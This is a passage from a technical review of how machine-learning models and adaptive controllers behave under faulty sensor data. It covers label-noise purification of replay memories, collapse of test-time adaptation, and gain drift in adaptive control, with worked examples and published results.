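Self-purified replay (SPR), from 2021, collects incoming data in a temporary memory, selects the examples that seem clean, and moves them to a second, purified memory. The network then learns from both memories without using labels. PuriDivER, from 2022, uses one memory and balances purity and diversity when choosing what to keep, because a memory chosen for purity alone would tend to fill with easy, similar examples.

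Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024), in *May the Forgetting Be with You*, point out that the small-loss test gets weaker in continual learning. A network that builds on earlier knowledge learns new examples quickly, including the wrong ones, so the gap in loss soon closes. Their method, alternate replay, reopens the gap by making the network forget:

1. In one pass through the new data, the network trains on the new data and the memory together, and the memory stays unchanged.
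2. Before the next pass, the software saves the network's parameters. It then trains on new data only, so the network begins to forget the memory. The loss on mislabelled examples rises faster than the loss on correct ones.
3. During this pass, the quarter of each new batch with the lowest loss become candidates for storage.
4. To make room, the software tends to delete high-loss examples if they belong to the current task and low-loss ones if they belong to earlier tasks. The second rule preserves difficult but useful old examples.
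5. At the end of the pass, the software restores the saved parameters, and the cycle begins again.

An optional last step, consolidation, treats the doubtful examples as unlabelled. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with 40% of the labels replaced at random. SPHERE is Sun and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Millunzi and colleagues, 50 passes per task | Sun and colleagues, one pass |
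|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 14.6% | 10.2% |
| PuriDivER | 24.4% | 37.2% |
| PuriDivER, memory fixed after the first pass | 37.6% | not tested |
| Alternate replay, or its sampling rule | 38.6% | 32.6% |
| Ordinary replay with SPHERE | not tested | 12.2% |
| PuriDivER with SPHERE | not tested | 39.1% |

Purification helps a lot against random errors, but the best method depends on how often the network sees the data. Alternate replay performs better with many passes, while PuriDivER performs better with only one, as in most sensor streams. PuriDivER's rise from 24.4% to 37.6% also supports Millunzi and colleagues' diagnosis, since the only change was to stop updating the memory before the loss gap closed. On food photographs with real labelling errors, alternate replay again scored slightly higher than the adjusted PuriDivER, at 29.9% against 28.6%.

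SPHERE changes how often stored examples are replayed, without removing any from the memory. It calculates the same loss increases as MIR, then averages each one with those of similar stored examples, giving the closest neighbours the most weight. A second step moves replay towards regions where losses are rising together, with a penalty for moving it far. Finally, SPHERE mixes the result with uniform replay so that every example can still be replayed. In the table, SPHERE alone adds 2 points to ordinary replay, far less than purification does. With correct labels, it lowered accuracy in three of six comparisons.

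Cao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ErrorEraser*, instead try to remove errors after the network has learned them. While the network learns a task, a second model estimates how common each example's internal features are among examples with the same label. The method treats the examples with the rarest features as probable errors. It adds a dummy class to the network, trains the network to put those examples in it, and then deletes the class.

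With 50% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, ErrorEraser raised final accuracy from 69.5% to 78.3% for a method that protects old parameters. Without ErrorEraser, the same method reached only 74.9% on correct labels, so some of the gain must come from something other than removing errors, perhaps the extra training signal from the density model. On WebVision, a set of web images with real errors, final accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points. In Cao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, SPR reached 73.9% but took about 20,000 seconds per task, while ErrorEraser took about 70.

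### Faults that look like clean data

Random label errors are detectable because they contradict each other, but sensor faults often produce errors that are consistent. If a scale that supplies the size labels reads 10 g too heavy, it puts every apple between 140 and 150 g in the grade that starts at 150 g. A model can learn that rule easily, so its loss on the wrong labels will be small.

In the example with the bright line, every label is correct, so looking for wrong labels wouldn't help. The small-loss test could even make things worse. Take the model that judges by the line alone, and calculate its loss on each kind of picture:

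| Picture | Number in 200 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bruised, line | 40 | 0.05 |
| Sound, no line | 98 | 0.48 |
| Bruised, no line | 60 | 0.97 |
| Sound, line | 2 | 3.04 |

If the software stores the quarter of the pictures with the lowest loss, as alternate replay does, it takes all 40 bruised apples with lines and 10 of the sound apples without them. Lines appear in 21% of the stream but in 80% of the stored pictures. The software also rejects all 62 counterexamples, so lines are a strong clue to bruising in the stream but a perfect one in the stored pictures. If the model also recognised bruises, it would have a small loss on other pictures too, and the distortion would be milder.

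Alternate replay's forgetting step wouldn't expose these pictures while the fault lasts, because the network keeps learning the same association from the new data. Once the task ends, the deletion rule tends to keep past examples with high loss. Pictures of sound apples with lines would be among them and are the most useful counterexamples, but the filter would already have kept them out of the replay memory.

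ErrorEraser's density test can mistake repeated errors for normal data. A sensor stuck for 100 readings can produce 100 nearly identical records, which form a dense cluster and look typical. A rare but genuine event, such as overheating, looks more suspicious. The distance-based anomaly detector had the same weakness. Cao and colleagues assume that errors are randomly distributed, but a stuck sensor violates that assumption.

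SPHERE relies on neighbours, and its averaging formula shows what happens when a fault affects them too. If an example's own loss increase is δ, its neighbours' weighted average is a and their total weight is n, the new score is

a + (δ − a)/(1 + n)

The mislabelled apple has δ = 0.69. With n = 4, if the neighbours are correctly labelled and their losses don't change, a is 0 and the score falls to 0.14. If the same fault mislabelled the neighbours, a is also 0.69 and the score stays at 0.69, so the method gives the whole faulty group priority. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that systematic corruption can survive the averaging, and their proofs assume that the random part of each loss change is independent of the others.

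Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback*, classify an example as clean only if the model prefers its given label both when it first assesses the example and again after further training. An isolated error is unlikely to pass both checks, but a fault that lasts through the training in between can pass the second more easily than the first, because the model has by then learned the fault. Their experiments used text with randomly replaced labels, so they didn't test lasting faults.

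The closest experimental evidence comes from Millunzi and colleagues, who also tested errors that confuse only related classes. With 40% of the labels wrong, ordinary replay scored 18.9% with these errors, compared with 14.6% with random ones. Alternate replay without consolidation did worse with them, scoring 29.3% compared with 38.6%. Its advantage over ordinary replay shrank from 24 points to 10, even though the errors were scattered through the data instead of arriving in one long run.

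A test closer to a sensor fault would apply the same corruption to a continuous stretch of the stream and then restore good data. It should also record the time and sensor for each stored example. A purifier could use those records to detect that most of the pictures it ranks as cleanest came from one camera on one afternoon, which it can't detect from the loss alone.

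## Models that adapt to unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation uses no labels, unlike the methods for purifying a replay memory, which start with labels that are partly wrong. If the apple inspector leaves and the camera keeps running, the model can adapt only to the new pictures and its own predictions about them. A faulty target sensor can no longer corrupt what the model learns, but the model also has no external check on its predictions.

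### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal h:

h′ = γ·(h − μ)/σ + β

Training sets the scale γ and the shift β. The mean μ and standard deviation σ also come from the training data, and a frozen model keeps using those values. The simplest form of adaptation recalculates μ and σ from each new batch of inputs and leaves everything else unchanged.

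If a signal has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and γ is 1 and β is 0, a value of 12 becomes 1. If a camera fault then adds 4 to every value, the frozen model turns the resulting 16 into 3. The batch mean also rises by 4, to 14, so the adapting model still turns the 16 into 1. Because it recalculates the statistics for every batch, it retains no effect of the fault after the camera is repaired.

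The method corrects for a change in the fruit as if it were a change in the camera. If bruised apples average 12 on this signal, a batch of only bruised apples has a mean of 12, and normalisation shifts that mean to 0, the value of an ordinary apple.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) measured the benefit on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five severities. Re-estimating the statistics raised average accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. Tent, which does the same and also trains on its own predictions, raised it by 13.3. Most of Tent's gain therefore came from re-estimating the statistics, which does not change the parameters.

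### How a wrong prediction reinforces itself

Tent adjusts γ and β to reduce the average entropy of the model's predictions. For one input, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the classes and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Reducing it makes the model more confident in whatever it already predicts.

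With two classes, a single step shows the danger. Let u be the log-odds that an apple is bruised, p the corresponding probability, and c a constant that the model adds to every u. A gradient step on the entropy changes c by

α·u·p(1 − p)

where α is the step size. The sign of u decides the direction, so the model's current guess acts as the target.

A smudge on the lens makes a sound apple look bruised, with u = 1 and p = 0.73. With a deliberately large step size of 1, c rises by 0.20, and the model now gives a 77% chance that the apple in the same picture is bruised. The next apple is also sound, and before the update its log-odds would have been −0.1, so the model would have classified it correctly and lowered c slightly. Its log-odds are now 0.1, so the model classifies it as bruised and raises c again.

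Correct predictions can stop this. Suppose sound apples normally have log-odds of −2, bruised ones have log-odds of 2, and the two kinds alternate. If a fault adds 1 to both, the values become −1 and 3. The less confident predictions, which are those for sound apples, produce the larger updates here, so c falls until it cancels the fault.

If the fault adds 1.7, the values are −0.3 and 3.7. A frozen model would still classify every apple correctly. But updates shrink to zero as u approaches 0, so the updates from sound apples no longer outweigh those from bruised ones, and c rises. Eventually the adapting model classifies every apple as bruised. This is an extreme case of collapse, in which an adapting model becomes less accurate than the model it started from.

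The tipping point is an offset of about 1.62. With a step size of 0.1, c passes that value after about 340 apples, and repairing the camera after that doesn't restore the model. In a real network, Tent's batch statistics would cancel much of a constant offset, so the example applies best to errors that normalisation doesn't remove, such as a smudge that covers only part of the picture.

Batch size and learning rate both affect the risk. In *AcTTA*, Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) ran Tent on CIFAR-100-C, a similar dataset with 100 classes. At a learning rate of 0.001, its error was 35.6% with batches of 64 images and 87.8% with batches of 4. Small batches give poor estimates of the statistics and require more updates for the same number of images. Lowering the rate to 0.0001 reduced the error to 57.4% with batches of 4 but raised it to 38.9% with batches of 64. Tent is therefore riskier on a small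 device that can hold only a few readings.

### Learning from an averaged teacher

Another family of methods keeps two copies of the model. The teacher's predictions serve as pseudo-labels for the student. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *CTTA-T*, who adapt language models in this way, write the student's loss as

L = −Σ p_T ln p_S

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give each class. After each update, the teacher moves a little towards the student:

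θ_T ← a·θ_T + (1 − a)·θ_S

Here θ stands for each copy's parameters, and a is usually 0.999.

In the apple example, the student's constant c changes by α(p_T − p_S), where p_T and p_S are now the teacher's and student's probabilities that the apple is bruised. If the two copies have the same parameters and receive the same picture, these probabilities are equal and the student doesn't change, so these methods distort the picture for at least one of them. If the teacher gives the smudged apple a 73% chance of being bruised and the student gives a distorted version 65%, the update raises the student's probability of bruising. The teacher's parameters later move a thousandth of the way towards the student's.

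Averaging protects the teacher from a single bad update, but it offers little protection against a lasting error. The teacher is updated with the same formula as the moving baseline in a fault monitor, with a step of 0.1% instead of 5%. After n updates, the original parameters have a weight of 0.999ⁿ in the teacher. That weight falls to about 10% after one pass through the most severe CIFAR-10-C images (2,344 updates with batches of 64) and to practically zero after 20 passes.

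Liu and colleagues vary the averaging rate, giving the student more weight when they estimate a larger shift between the old and new data. That suits a language model that moves from film reviews to restaurant reviews. But a sudden sensor fault would also look like a large shift, so the teacher would learn it faster.

### Does adaptation collapse?

Two recent papers seem to disagree. In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha reported no collapse in a stream of 256 batches from CIFAR-10-C. In September, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, reported that Tent collapsed on the same dataset and that an averaged teacher only postpones collapse. The two set-ups have a lot in common:

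| | August study | September study |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 6 kinds of damage, highest severity | 15 kinds of damage, highest severity |
| Model | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-28 |
| Its accuracy without adaptation, all 15 kinds | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Tent's learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Updates in the stream | 256 | 2,344 per pass, up to 20 passes |
| Methods with a teacher | None | Four |

Both models came from the same public collection. The August paper doesn't state the batch size for its stream, but each accuracy it reports for a block of 32 batches matches a whole number of images out of 2,048, so each batch probably held 64 images, as in the September study. The main difference is therefore the length of the stream.

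The August stream repeated two kinds of damage after 160 other batches. The second time, Tent's accuracy on images with random noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4%, and its accuracy on motion blur hardly changed. In the September study, Tent averaged 77.8% over one pass but 20.1% over 20 passes, so the last 19 must have averaged about 17%, compared with 10% for guessing. Re-estimating only the statistics gave an accuracy of 79.2% over one pass and 79.1% over 20.

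Tent had therefore already fallen slightly behind the simpler method during the first pass. When Guha Majumdar and Saha restarted it for each kind of damage, it led 81.4% to 79.6% at the highest severity. The two results are consistent if errors build up slowly and become visible some time after the first few hundred updates. If a camera filled one batch a minute, the August stream would last about four hours and 20 passes would last a month.

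The August study didn't test averaged teachers, so it doesn't show whether they are safe. Sójka and colleagues tested four methods that use an averaged teacher. The table shows accuracy with batches of 64, averaged over the whole stream. ImageNet-C applies the same kinds of damage to larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Method and teacher | CIFAR-10-C, 1 pass | CIFAR-10-C, 20 passes | ImageNet-C, 1 pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes |
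|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% | 56.5% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| AdaContrast, averaged | 82.6% | 81.8% | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| AdaContrast, fixed | 82.4% | 85.4% | 35.1% | 40.4% |
| CoTTA, averaged | 82.2% | 56.0% | 36.8% | 52.8% |
| CoTTA, fixed | 68.6% | 68.3% | 31.7% | 35.4% |
| RoTTA, averaged | 80.9% | 82.3% | 32.4% | 13.2% |
| RoTTA, fixed | 76.7% | 79.7% | 30.6% | 32.9% |
| PETAL, averaged | 76.6% | 56.3% | 32.9% | 36.8% |
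| PETAL, fixed | 78.5% | 78.8% | 34.2% | 32.3% |

All the averaged-teacher methods perform well after one pass, and most earlier evaluations stopped there. Some still perform well over 20 passes, but the one-pass results don't show which ones will. On CCC, a stream of 7.5 million images without repeats, all four averaged-teacher methods scored below the unadapted model.

### What a fixed teacher costs

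The fixed teacher in the table keeps its original parameters, which is the same as setting a to 1. It still makes mistakes on damaged images, but the student's errors can't make its pseudo-labels worse. Sójka and colleagues also measured the share of images that the original model classified correctly and the adapted one got wrong. In most tests, this share grew over time with an averaged teacher but stayed steady with a fixed one.

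In most of the tests, the student became more accurate than its fixed teacher, probably because matching predictions across distorted copies of a picture is itself useful training. A fixed teacher should also help the student recover from a sensor fault, because once the sensor is repaired, the teacher is as accurate as it was before the fault.

Over five datasets and two batch sizes, the averaged teachers ended at least one percentage point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 cases, and the fixed teachers did so in 3. All three involved batches of 10 images. Collapse is therefore much rarer with a fixed teacher, but a fixed teacher does not entirely prevent it.

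Keeping the teacher close to its original parameters slows adaptation. CoTTA's averaged teacher reached 52.8% on the long ImageNet-C stream, and the result was 17 points worse when the teacher was kept fixed. A very slow teacher, with a = 0.9999, looked like a good compromise over 20 passes but had fallen behind the fixed one by the end of a 100-pass run. Averaging ten times more slowly still lets the original parameters fade, but over ten times as long.

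Sójka and colleagues also tried letting the teacher adapt during the first pass and then freezing it. This raised CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 35.4% to 45.0%, but on a set of drawings and other artwork it lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 49.1%, below the unadapted model's 54.7%. With a sensor, this schedule would need known good readings at the start, because the frozen teacher would keep whatever it had learned from a fault during that period.

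### Resetting the model

In 2023, Press and colleagues proposed a blunter remedy called RDumb, which resets all the model's parameters to their original values at regular intervals. Any damage lasts only until the next reset, but each reset also erases everything useful the model has learned since the previous one.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) measured that loss and proposed a more selective reset. Its experiments used three difficulty levels of CCC, in which one kind of damage gradually fades out while another fades in. The table shows results for ETA, which minimises entropy like Tent but trains only on confident predictions that differ from recent ones.

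| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA without resets | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA, full reset every 1,000 batches | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA, selective reset | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |

ETA failed on the hard level despite its confidence check. Wrong predictions made with high confidence pass the check, just as undetected faults enter the training data of a monitor that trains on every reading that raised no alarm.

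About 40% of the full resets on the hard level lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points between the ten batches before and the ten after. The model then needed an average of 214 batches to recover, a fifth of the time until the next reset. The other resets raised accuracy by 4.3 points. On average, a full reset lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the short run, and it helped overall only because it prevented larger losses later.

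The selective method decides when to reset by checking whether the predictions are concentrating on a few classes:

1. The software averages the network's raw class scores over the batch and converts the result into probabilities p.
2. It calculates the concentration C = Σ p ln p. With two classes, C is −0.69 if they are equally likely and −0.33 if one has 90% of the probability.
3. If C is above its own running average, the software resets part of the network.
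4. The further C is above the average, the more layers it resets, starting from the output, where errors from wrong labels tend to appear first.

A penalty then pulls the parameters that mattered most for earlier data back towards their average values from before the reset. About 38% of these resets also lowered accuracy, but only by 2.5 points on average, and recovery took 32 batches. With a different base method, ROID, the extra computation increased processing time per batch from 0.125 to 0.2 seconds.

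Resetting a model too late can leave it less accurate than never resetting it. When Lim and colleagues delayed resets until C was 0.01 above its running average, ETA's accuracy on a repeated ImageNet-C stream fell from 36.9% to 28.3%, below the 35.9% it reached without any resets. The delay had given corrupted parameters time to enter the stored averages used to restore the model.

A camera stuck on one picture would probably trigger a selective reset, since every prediction would be the same. A fault that made some sound apples look bruised and as many bruised ones look sound might not trigger one, because the mix of predictions would stay the same. A long run of bruised apples could trigger a reset even without a fault. Lim and colleagues consider such false alarms harmless, since one-sided batches mislead the model anyway. In one test, accuracy improved when they made these false alarms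 more common.

Full resets remain hard to beat. In Sójka and colleagues' own comparison over five long streams, RDumb averaged 53.3% with batches of 64, against 50.4% for the best fixed-teacher method. With batches of 10, the fixed teacher led by 48.8% to 46.2%. They object to the sudden drops after each reset, which could matter more than the average in a machine that has to work all the time. If a sensor fault lasts for weeks, each full reset also erases what the model has learned to compensate for it.

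### How closely image corruptions resemble sensor faults

Most of this evidence comes from pictures that software has damaged. Some kinds of damage have a rough equivalent among sensor faults:

| Sensor fault | Closest damage in CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Bias | Brightness |
| Gain error | Contrast |
| Excess noise | Gaussian and shot noise |
| Spike | Impulse noise, which hits single pixels |
| Drift | None, though CCC's gradual changes come close |
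| Stuck-at or dropout | None |

Other kinds aren't sensor faults at all. Snow and fog change the scene, and a working camera should record them.

The benefit of adaptation differs greatly between the rows. In the August study, Tent gained an average of 28 points on the three kinds of noise. It did worse than the frozen model in 6 of the 75 conditions, including the three mildest levels of brightness and the mildest level of contrast. The largest loss was 1.1 points, but the losses suggest that a small bias or gain error in a camera is a poor reason to start adapting, because the frozen model already handles such errors well.

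The streams are also simpler than real faults. The software damages every picture in a block to the same degree, whereas a loose cable may affect one picture in ten. The pictures usually arrive with their classes in random order. When Sójka and colleagues grouped them by class, accuracy fell even with fixed teachers. The CIFAR-10-C streams also go from one kind of damage to the next without returning to clean pictures, so they don't measure what the model has kept after a fault is repaired.

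One of Sójka and colleagues' tests returns to good conditions. It repeats a driving sequence 20 times, each time going from clear daylight to night. On a measure of how well the models outlined objects, CoTTA scored 50.9% with an averaged teacher and 60.8% with a fixed one, while the unadapted model scored 58.4%. Nightfall is a real change in the scene, so this is not a test of a broken and repaired camera.

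### Faults in two channels at once

A second sensor could in principle correct the first, but a shared cause, such as rain or a failing power supply, can damage the data from both. In *AVROBUSTBENCH*, Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025) simulated 15 such causes in video clips with sound. For rain, they added drops to the picture and the noise of a downpour to the soundtrack. The table shows how accurately the model recognised the events in clips from one dataset, VGGSound-2C, at the highest severity. The model scored 65.5% on undamaged clips.

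| Method | Only video damaged | Only sound damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.0% | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Tent | 55.6% | 28.9% | 19.1% |
| READ | 55.2% | 53.3% | 38.7% |
| AV2C | 55.2% | 54.8% | 44.1% |

Tent failed mostly because of the sound, which carries more of the useful information in this dataset. READ changes how the model combines sound and video so that the model can rely more on the cleaner one. This helps less when both are damaged. AV2C, Maharana and colleagues' own method, does the same but gives less weight to uncertain predictions. When only the video was damaged, none of the three improved on the frozen model.

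When both the sound and the picture contained random noise, the way READ combined them became steadily more one-sided. The attention from sound to picture, which measures how much the model uses the picture when it processes the sound, rose by about half over 100 updates, and the imbalance carried over to later batches. The two-sensor line model also came to rely too much on one input, but only after one of its sensors had failed.

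On a second dataset, Kinetics-2C, Tent did no harm, scoring 58.3% compared with 58.2% without adaptation. Maharana and colleagues point out that a model is likely to be less certain with VGGSound's 309 classes, and Kinetics-2C has only 32. The length of the stream may also matter, since with batches of 16, Tent makes about 880 updates for each kind of damage on VGGSound-2C but only about 195 on Kinetics-2C.

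The simulation closest to an equipment fault silences the sound at random moments, as a bad microphone connection might, and rotates the picture, as if someone were handling the camera. It was the mildest of the 15 simulations on both datasets. On VGGSound-2C, the frozen model scored 54.9% and Tent 53.2%. Under random noise in both sound and picture, which leaves no stretch of sound clean, the frozen model scored 20.4% and Tent 1.0%.

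## Adaptive controllers with bad measurements

A controller's mistakes move the machine that its sensor measures, whereas a classifier that mislabels an apple doesn't change the apple. An adaptive controller also uses those measurements to tune its own parameters. Control engineers had worked out much of what can go wrong by the 1980s, and most of it can be explained using a controller with a single parameter.

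### A gain that can only rise

Suppose a balancing robot is tilted x degrees from upright. Left alone, it tips over, so even a small tilt grows. Control engineers call the machine under control the plant, and a simple model of this one is

dx/dt = ax + u

where a is positive and sets how fast the tilt grows, and u is the correction from the motors. The controller receives a reading y from a tilt sensor and pushes back in proportion to it:

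u = −ky

The factor k is the gain. With a correct reading, y = x and dx/dt = (a − k)x, so the robot returns to upright if k is larger than a. An engineer who doesn't know a can let the controller search for a large enough gain with the rule

dk/dt = y²

Sane, Bernstein and Sussmann describe this rule and its main weakness in *Lyapunov-Based Output-Feedback Adaptive Stabilization of Minimum Phase Second-Order Systems*. While the robot tilts, y² is positive and the gain rises. Once k exceeds a, the tilt shrinks towards zero and the gain levels off. But because y² is never negative, the gain can never fall, and persistent measurement noise keeps pushing it up. When Sane and colleagues simulated a different unstable plant with two small sine waves added to its readings, the output stayed bounded but the gain kept rising.

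A constant bias has the same effect, only more slowly. If the sensor reads b too high, then y = x + b. Substituting this into the model gives

dy/dt = −(k − a)y − ab

Once k is well above a, the reading settles close to the value that makes the right-hand side zero:

y ≈ −ab/(k − a)

For the sensor to read nearly zero, the robot has to lean at about −b. Holding it there takes a steady push from the motors, and this controller can only produce a steady push from a reading that isn't zero. The gain therefore keeps growing:

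dk/dt ≈ a²b²/(k − a)²

Multiplying both sides by (k − a)² and integrating gives (k − a)³/3 ≈ a²b²t, or

k − a ≈ (3a²b²t)^(1/3)

With a = 1 per second and a bias of 1°, the formula gives:

| Time since the fault began | k − a | Reading | True tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 3 | −0.33° | −1.33° |
| 5.6 minutes | 10 | −0.10° | −1.10° |
| 3.9 days | 100 | −0.01° | −1.01° |

In a numerical solution of the original equations that starts with the robot upright and k = 0, k − a is about 2.9 after 9 seconds and 10.0 after 5.6 minutes. The approximation is therefore good after the first few seconds.

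An operator watching the sensor's readings would see them improve from day to day. The robot leans at almost the same angle throughout. Only the gain gets worse, and few operators would monitor it.

Fast noise raises the gain much sooner than a bias of the same size, because the robot can't move quickly enough to cancel it. For a sine wave of amplitude A and angular frequency ω, the average of y² is about

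(A²/2)·(a² + ω²)/((k − a)² + ω²)

At an amplitude of 1° and a frequency of 10 radians per second, k − a rises from 0 to 10 in about 26 seconds, compared with 5.6 minutes for the bias.

### Why a high gain is dangerous

In the model above, a high gain does no harm by itself, but the model leaves out effects that make it harmful in real systems. Motors take time to respond, frames bend, and software takes time to process each reading.

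Suppose the motors act 0.1 seconds after the reading. At a low gain this hardly matters. At a high gain, the robot has already swung back by the time a strong correction arrives, so the correction pushes it too far the other way. For a delay τ, the loop becomes unstable when the gain reaches

k = √(a² + ω²), where ω = a·tan(ωτ)

Here ω is the smallest positive solution and gives the frequency of the oscillation. With a = 1 and τ = 0.1, the limit is about 15.1. A bias of 1° pushes the gain above this limit after roughly 15 minutes. A bias of 0.1° causes the same failure after about 26 hours. Once the oscillation starts, y² grows, which makes the gain rise faster.

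Repairing the sensor before that point doesn't lower the gain. If a technician removes the bias when k is 11, the robot is leaning at −1.1°, so the reading jumps from −0.1° to −1.1° and the motor command jumps from 1.1 to 12.1. In the model without a delay, the robot then returns to upright, but the gain stays at about 11.06.

### What the 1980s added

Sanei and French, in *A Comparison Between Two Robust Adaptive Controllers w.r.t a Non–singular Transient Cost*, prove a similar result for a controller that estimates a property of the plant. Their plant is

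dx/dt = θφ(x) + u + d

where θ is an unknown constant, φ is a known function that is zero only at x = 0, and d is a disturbance. The controller keeps an estimate θ̂ and uses it to cancel the unknown term:

u = −cx − θ̂φ(x)

dθ̂/dt = xφ(x)

If d is constant and not zero, the estimate θ̂ can't settle. It stops changing only at x = 0, where the disturbance immediately pushes x away again. Provided x stays bounded and doesn't change too abruptly, the controlled quantity x again looks better and better, going to zero while θ̂ grows without limit.

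The drift becomes visible when the disturbance changes. If φ(x) = x and the disturbance switches from d to −d, the control signal's rate of change jumps by 2d(c + θ̂), so the response is more violent the longer the estimate has drifted.

Sanei and French cite Peterson and Narendra's *Bounded error adaptive control* (1982) for one of the standard remedies, a dead zone. Peterson and Narendra assumed a disturbance of limited size, which is a weaker assumption than noise that averages to zero and also suits a biased sensor.

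In 1985, Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein published a more worrying result about dynamics that the designer's model omits. According to Sane and colleagues, the parameters of several adaptive controllers diverged and eventually made the system unstable. These controllers had stability proofs, but only for a plant of known structure. Both problems occur in the robot with a delay, where the bias drives the gain up and the omitted delay determines when that becomes dangerous.

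Another problem was bursting, in which a system runs quietly for a long time, suddenly oscillates, and then calms down again. In 1985, Anderson linked it to a lack of persistent excitation. While the plant hardly moves, noise can make the parameters drift until the loop becomes unstable. The oscillation then supplies the missing variation and brings the parameters back, and the drift starts again. *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) examines possible remedies and the limits that bursting sets on performance.

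Bursting makes an intermittent fault hard to diagnose. By the time an engineer inspects the machine, the oscillation has corrected the parameters that caused it, and the sensor may look normal.

### Dead zone, leakage and projection

The usual remedies change the rule that updates the parameter. The table shows three of them applied to the robot with a = 1. The last two columns give the approximate gain at which growth stops, ignoring the delay.

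| Remedy | Gain rule | Bias of 1° | Bias of 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | dk/dt = y² | No limit | No limit |
| Dead zone, η = 0.5 | dk/dt = y² if \|y\| > η, otherwise 0 | 3 | 21 |
| Leakage, σ = 0.01 | dk/dt = y² − σk | 5.3 | 22 |
| Projection, k_max = 10 | dk/dt = y² if k < k_max, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10 |

With the 0.1-second delay, the robot becomes unstable at 15.1. All three remedies would keep it safe with the smaller bias, but only projection would keep it safe with the larger one. None of them corrects the tilt, because every version of the controller still uses the biased reading.

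A dead zone stops adaptation while the reading is small enough to be noise, so the designer has to know how large the noise can get. *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control* (Sanei and French, 2004) sets the width to d_max/c, where d_max is a known upper limit on the disturbance and c is the fixed part of the feedback. If the disturbance later disappears, the system may still stop anywhere inside the dead zone instead of at zero, so a wide one reduces accuracy. The width is hard to choose for sensor faults mainly because a data sheet gives the noise of a working sensor, and a fault is by definition larger.

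Leakage, also called sigma-modification, makes the gain decay when nothing is pushing it up. It needs no limit on the noise, and the gain can fall again after a repair. But leakage can also reduce the gain below what the plant needs. Suppose the sensor works, the robot is upright, and the gain k is 10. With σ = 0.01, the gain drops below 1 after about 230 seconds, and the robot starts to tip again. If the gain has fallen to 0.1 when the tilt becomes noticeable, there is a burst even without a fault, in which the tilt peaks at about 0.9° before the gain recovers to about 1.9.

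In this simple example, the bursts get smaller and the robot ends up with a permanent tilt of √(σa), or 0.1°. Sane and colleagues also describe a version that multiplies the leakage by |y|, so the leakage disappears along with the error. This avoids the bursts but creates new resting points that depend on σ and makes the system considerably harder to analyse.

Projection keeps a parameter within fixed limits. For the robot with a delay, the limit has to be between 1 and 15.1, because the controller can't hold the robot up if the limit is any lower and isn't safe if it is any higher. An engineer who knew only that a was between 1 and 20 would have no safe limit to choose. Projection also lets the parameter drift to its limit, and even a tiny disturbance can keep the output from settling at zero.

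Sanei and French compared dead zones with projection by the worst-case sum of the peaks of the state, the control signal and the control signal's rate of change. The dead zone performs better if the designer's limit on the unknown parameter is loose enough, and projection performs better if the limit on the disturbance is loose enough and the parameter is sufficiently uncertain. Either advantage can become arbitrarily large. This favours projection where sensor faults are the main concern, since engineers usually know more about the range of a machine's properties than about how badly a sensor might fail.

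The fourth remedy, persistent excitation, leaves the update rule unchanged and keeps the plant moving. If a command makes x swing evenly around zero, a constant disturbance pushes θ̂ up during one half of the swing and down during the other, and the pushes roughly cancel. The drawback is that the machine must keep moving when it would otherwise rest. Excitation also doesn't correct false readings. A gain error grows and shrinks with the movement, so its effect on the estimate would not cancel.

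### A dead zone that needs no known limits

Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, combine a dead zone with feedback that becomes stronger as the gain rises. Their aim is to remove the need for known limits on both disturbances and parameters. Let V measure how far the system is from its target and ε be the error that the designer will tolerate. In terms of an adapted gain K, their rule is

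dK/dt = γ·max(V − ε, 0)

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. The gain rises only while the error is too large. What makes this work is the feedback itself, which contains terms that grow with K and with the state, so that a large enough K eventually overcomes any bounded disturbance. Karafyllis and Krstic prove that V ends up no larger than ε and that K approaches a finite value. They argue that none of the earlier methods achieves this without known limits.

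The robot's dead zone already works a little like this. Under a constant bias, the gain stops rising at a + ab/η for any positive width η, because a higher gain shrinks the reading. The new design extends the idea to a broad class of nonlinear systems. The designer must know the direction of the input's effect, but not its size.

The proof doesn't solve the problem of a faulty sensor, though, because it assumes the controller has exact measurements of the plant's state. With a biased sensor, the controller would bring the reading close to zero and leave the machine leaning. The proof also assumes that there is no delay and that the disturbances act on the plant in a way the control input could cancel if they were known. The final gain depends on the disturbance, so a large disturbance could still push the gain beyond what a real machine tolerates.

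### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound and above 350,000 feet. Its tail surfaces had a strong effect in dense air and almost none at the top of a flight, so no single control gain suited both conditions. The third aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive system, the MH-96, that adjusted the gains automatically.

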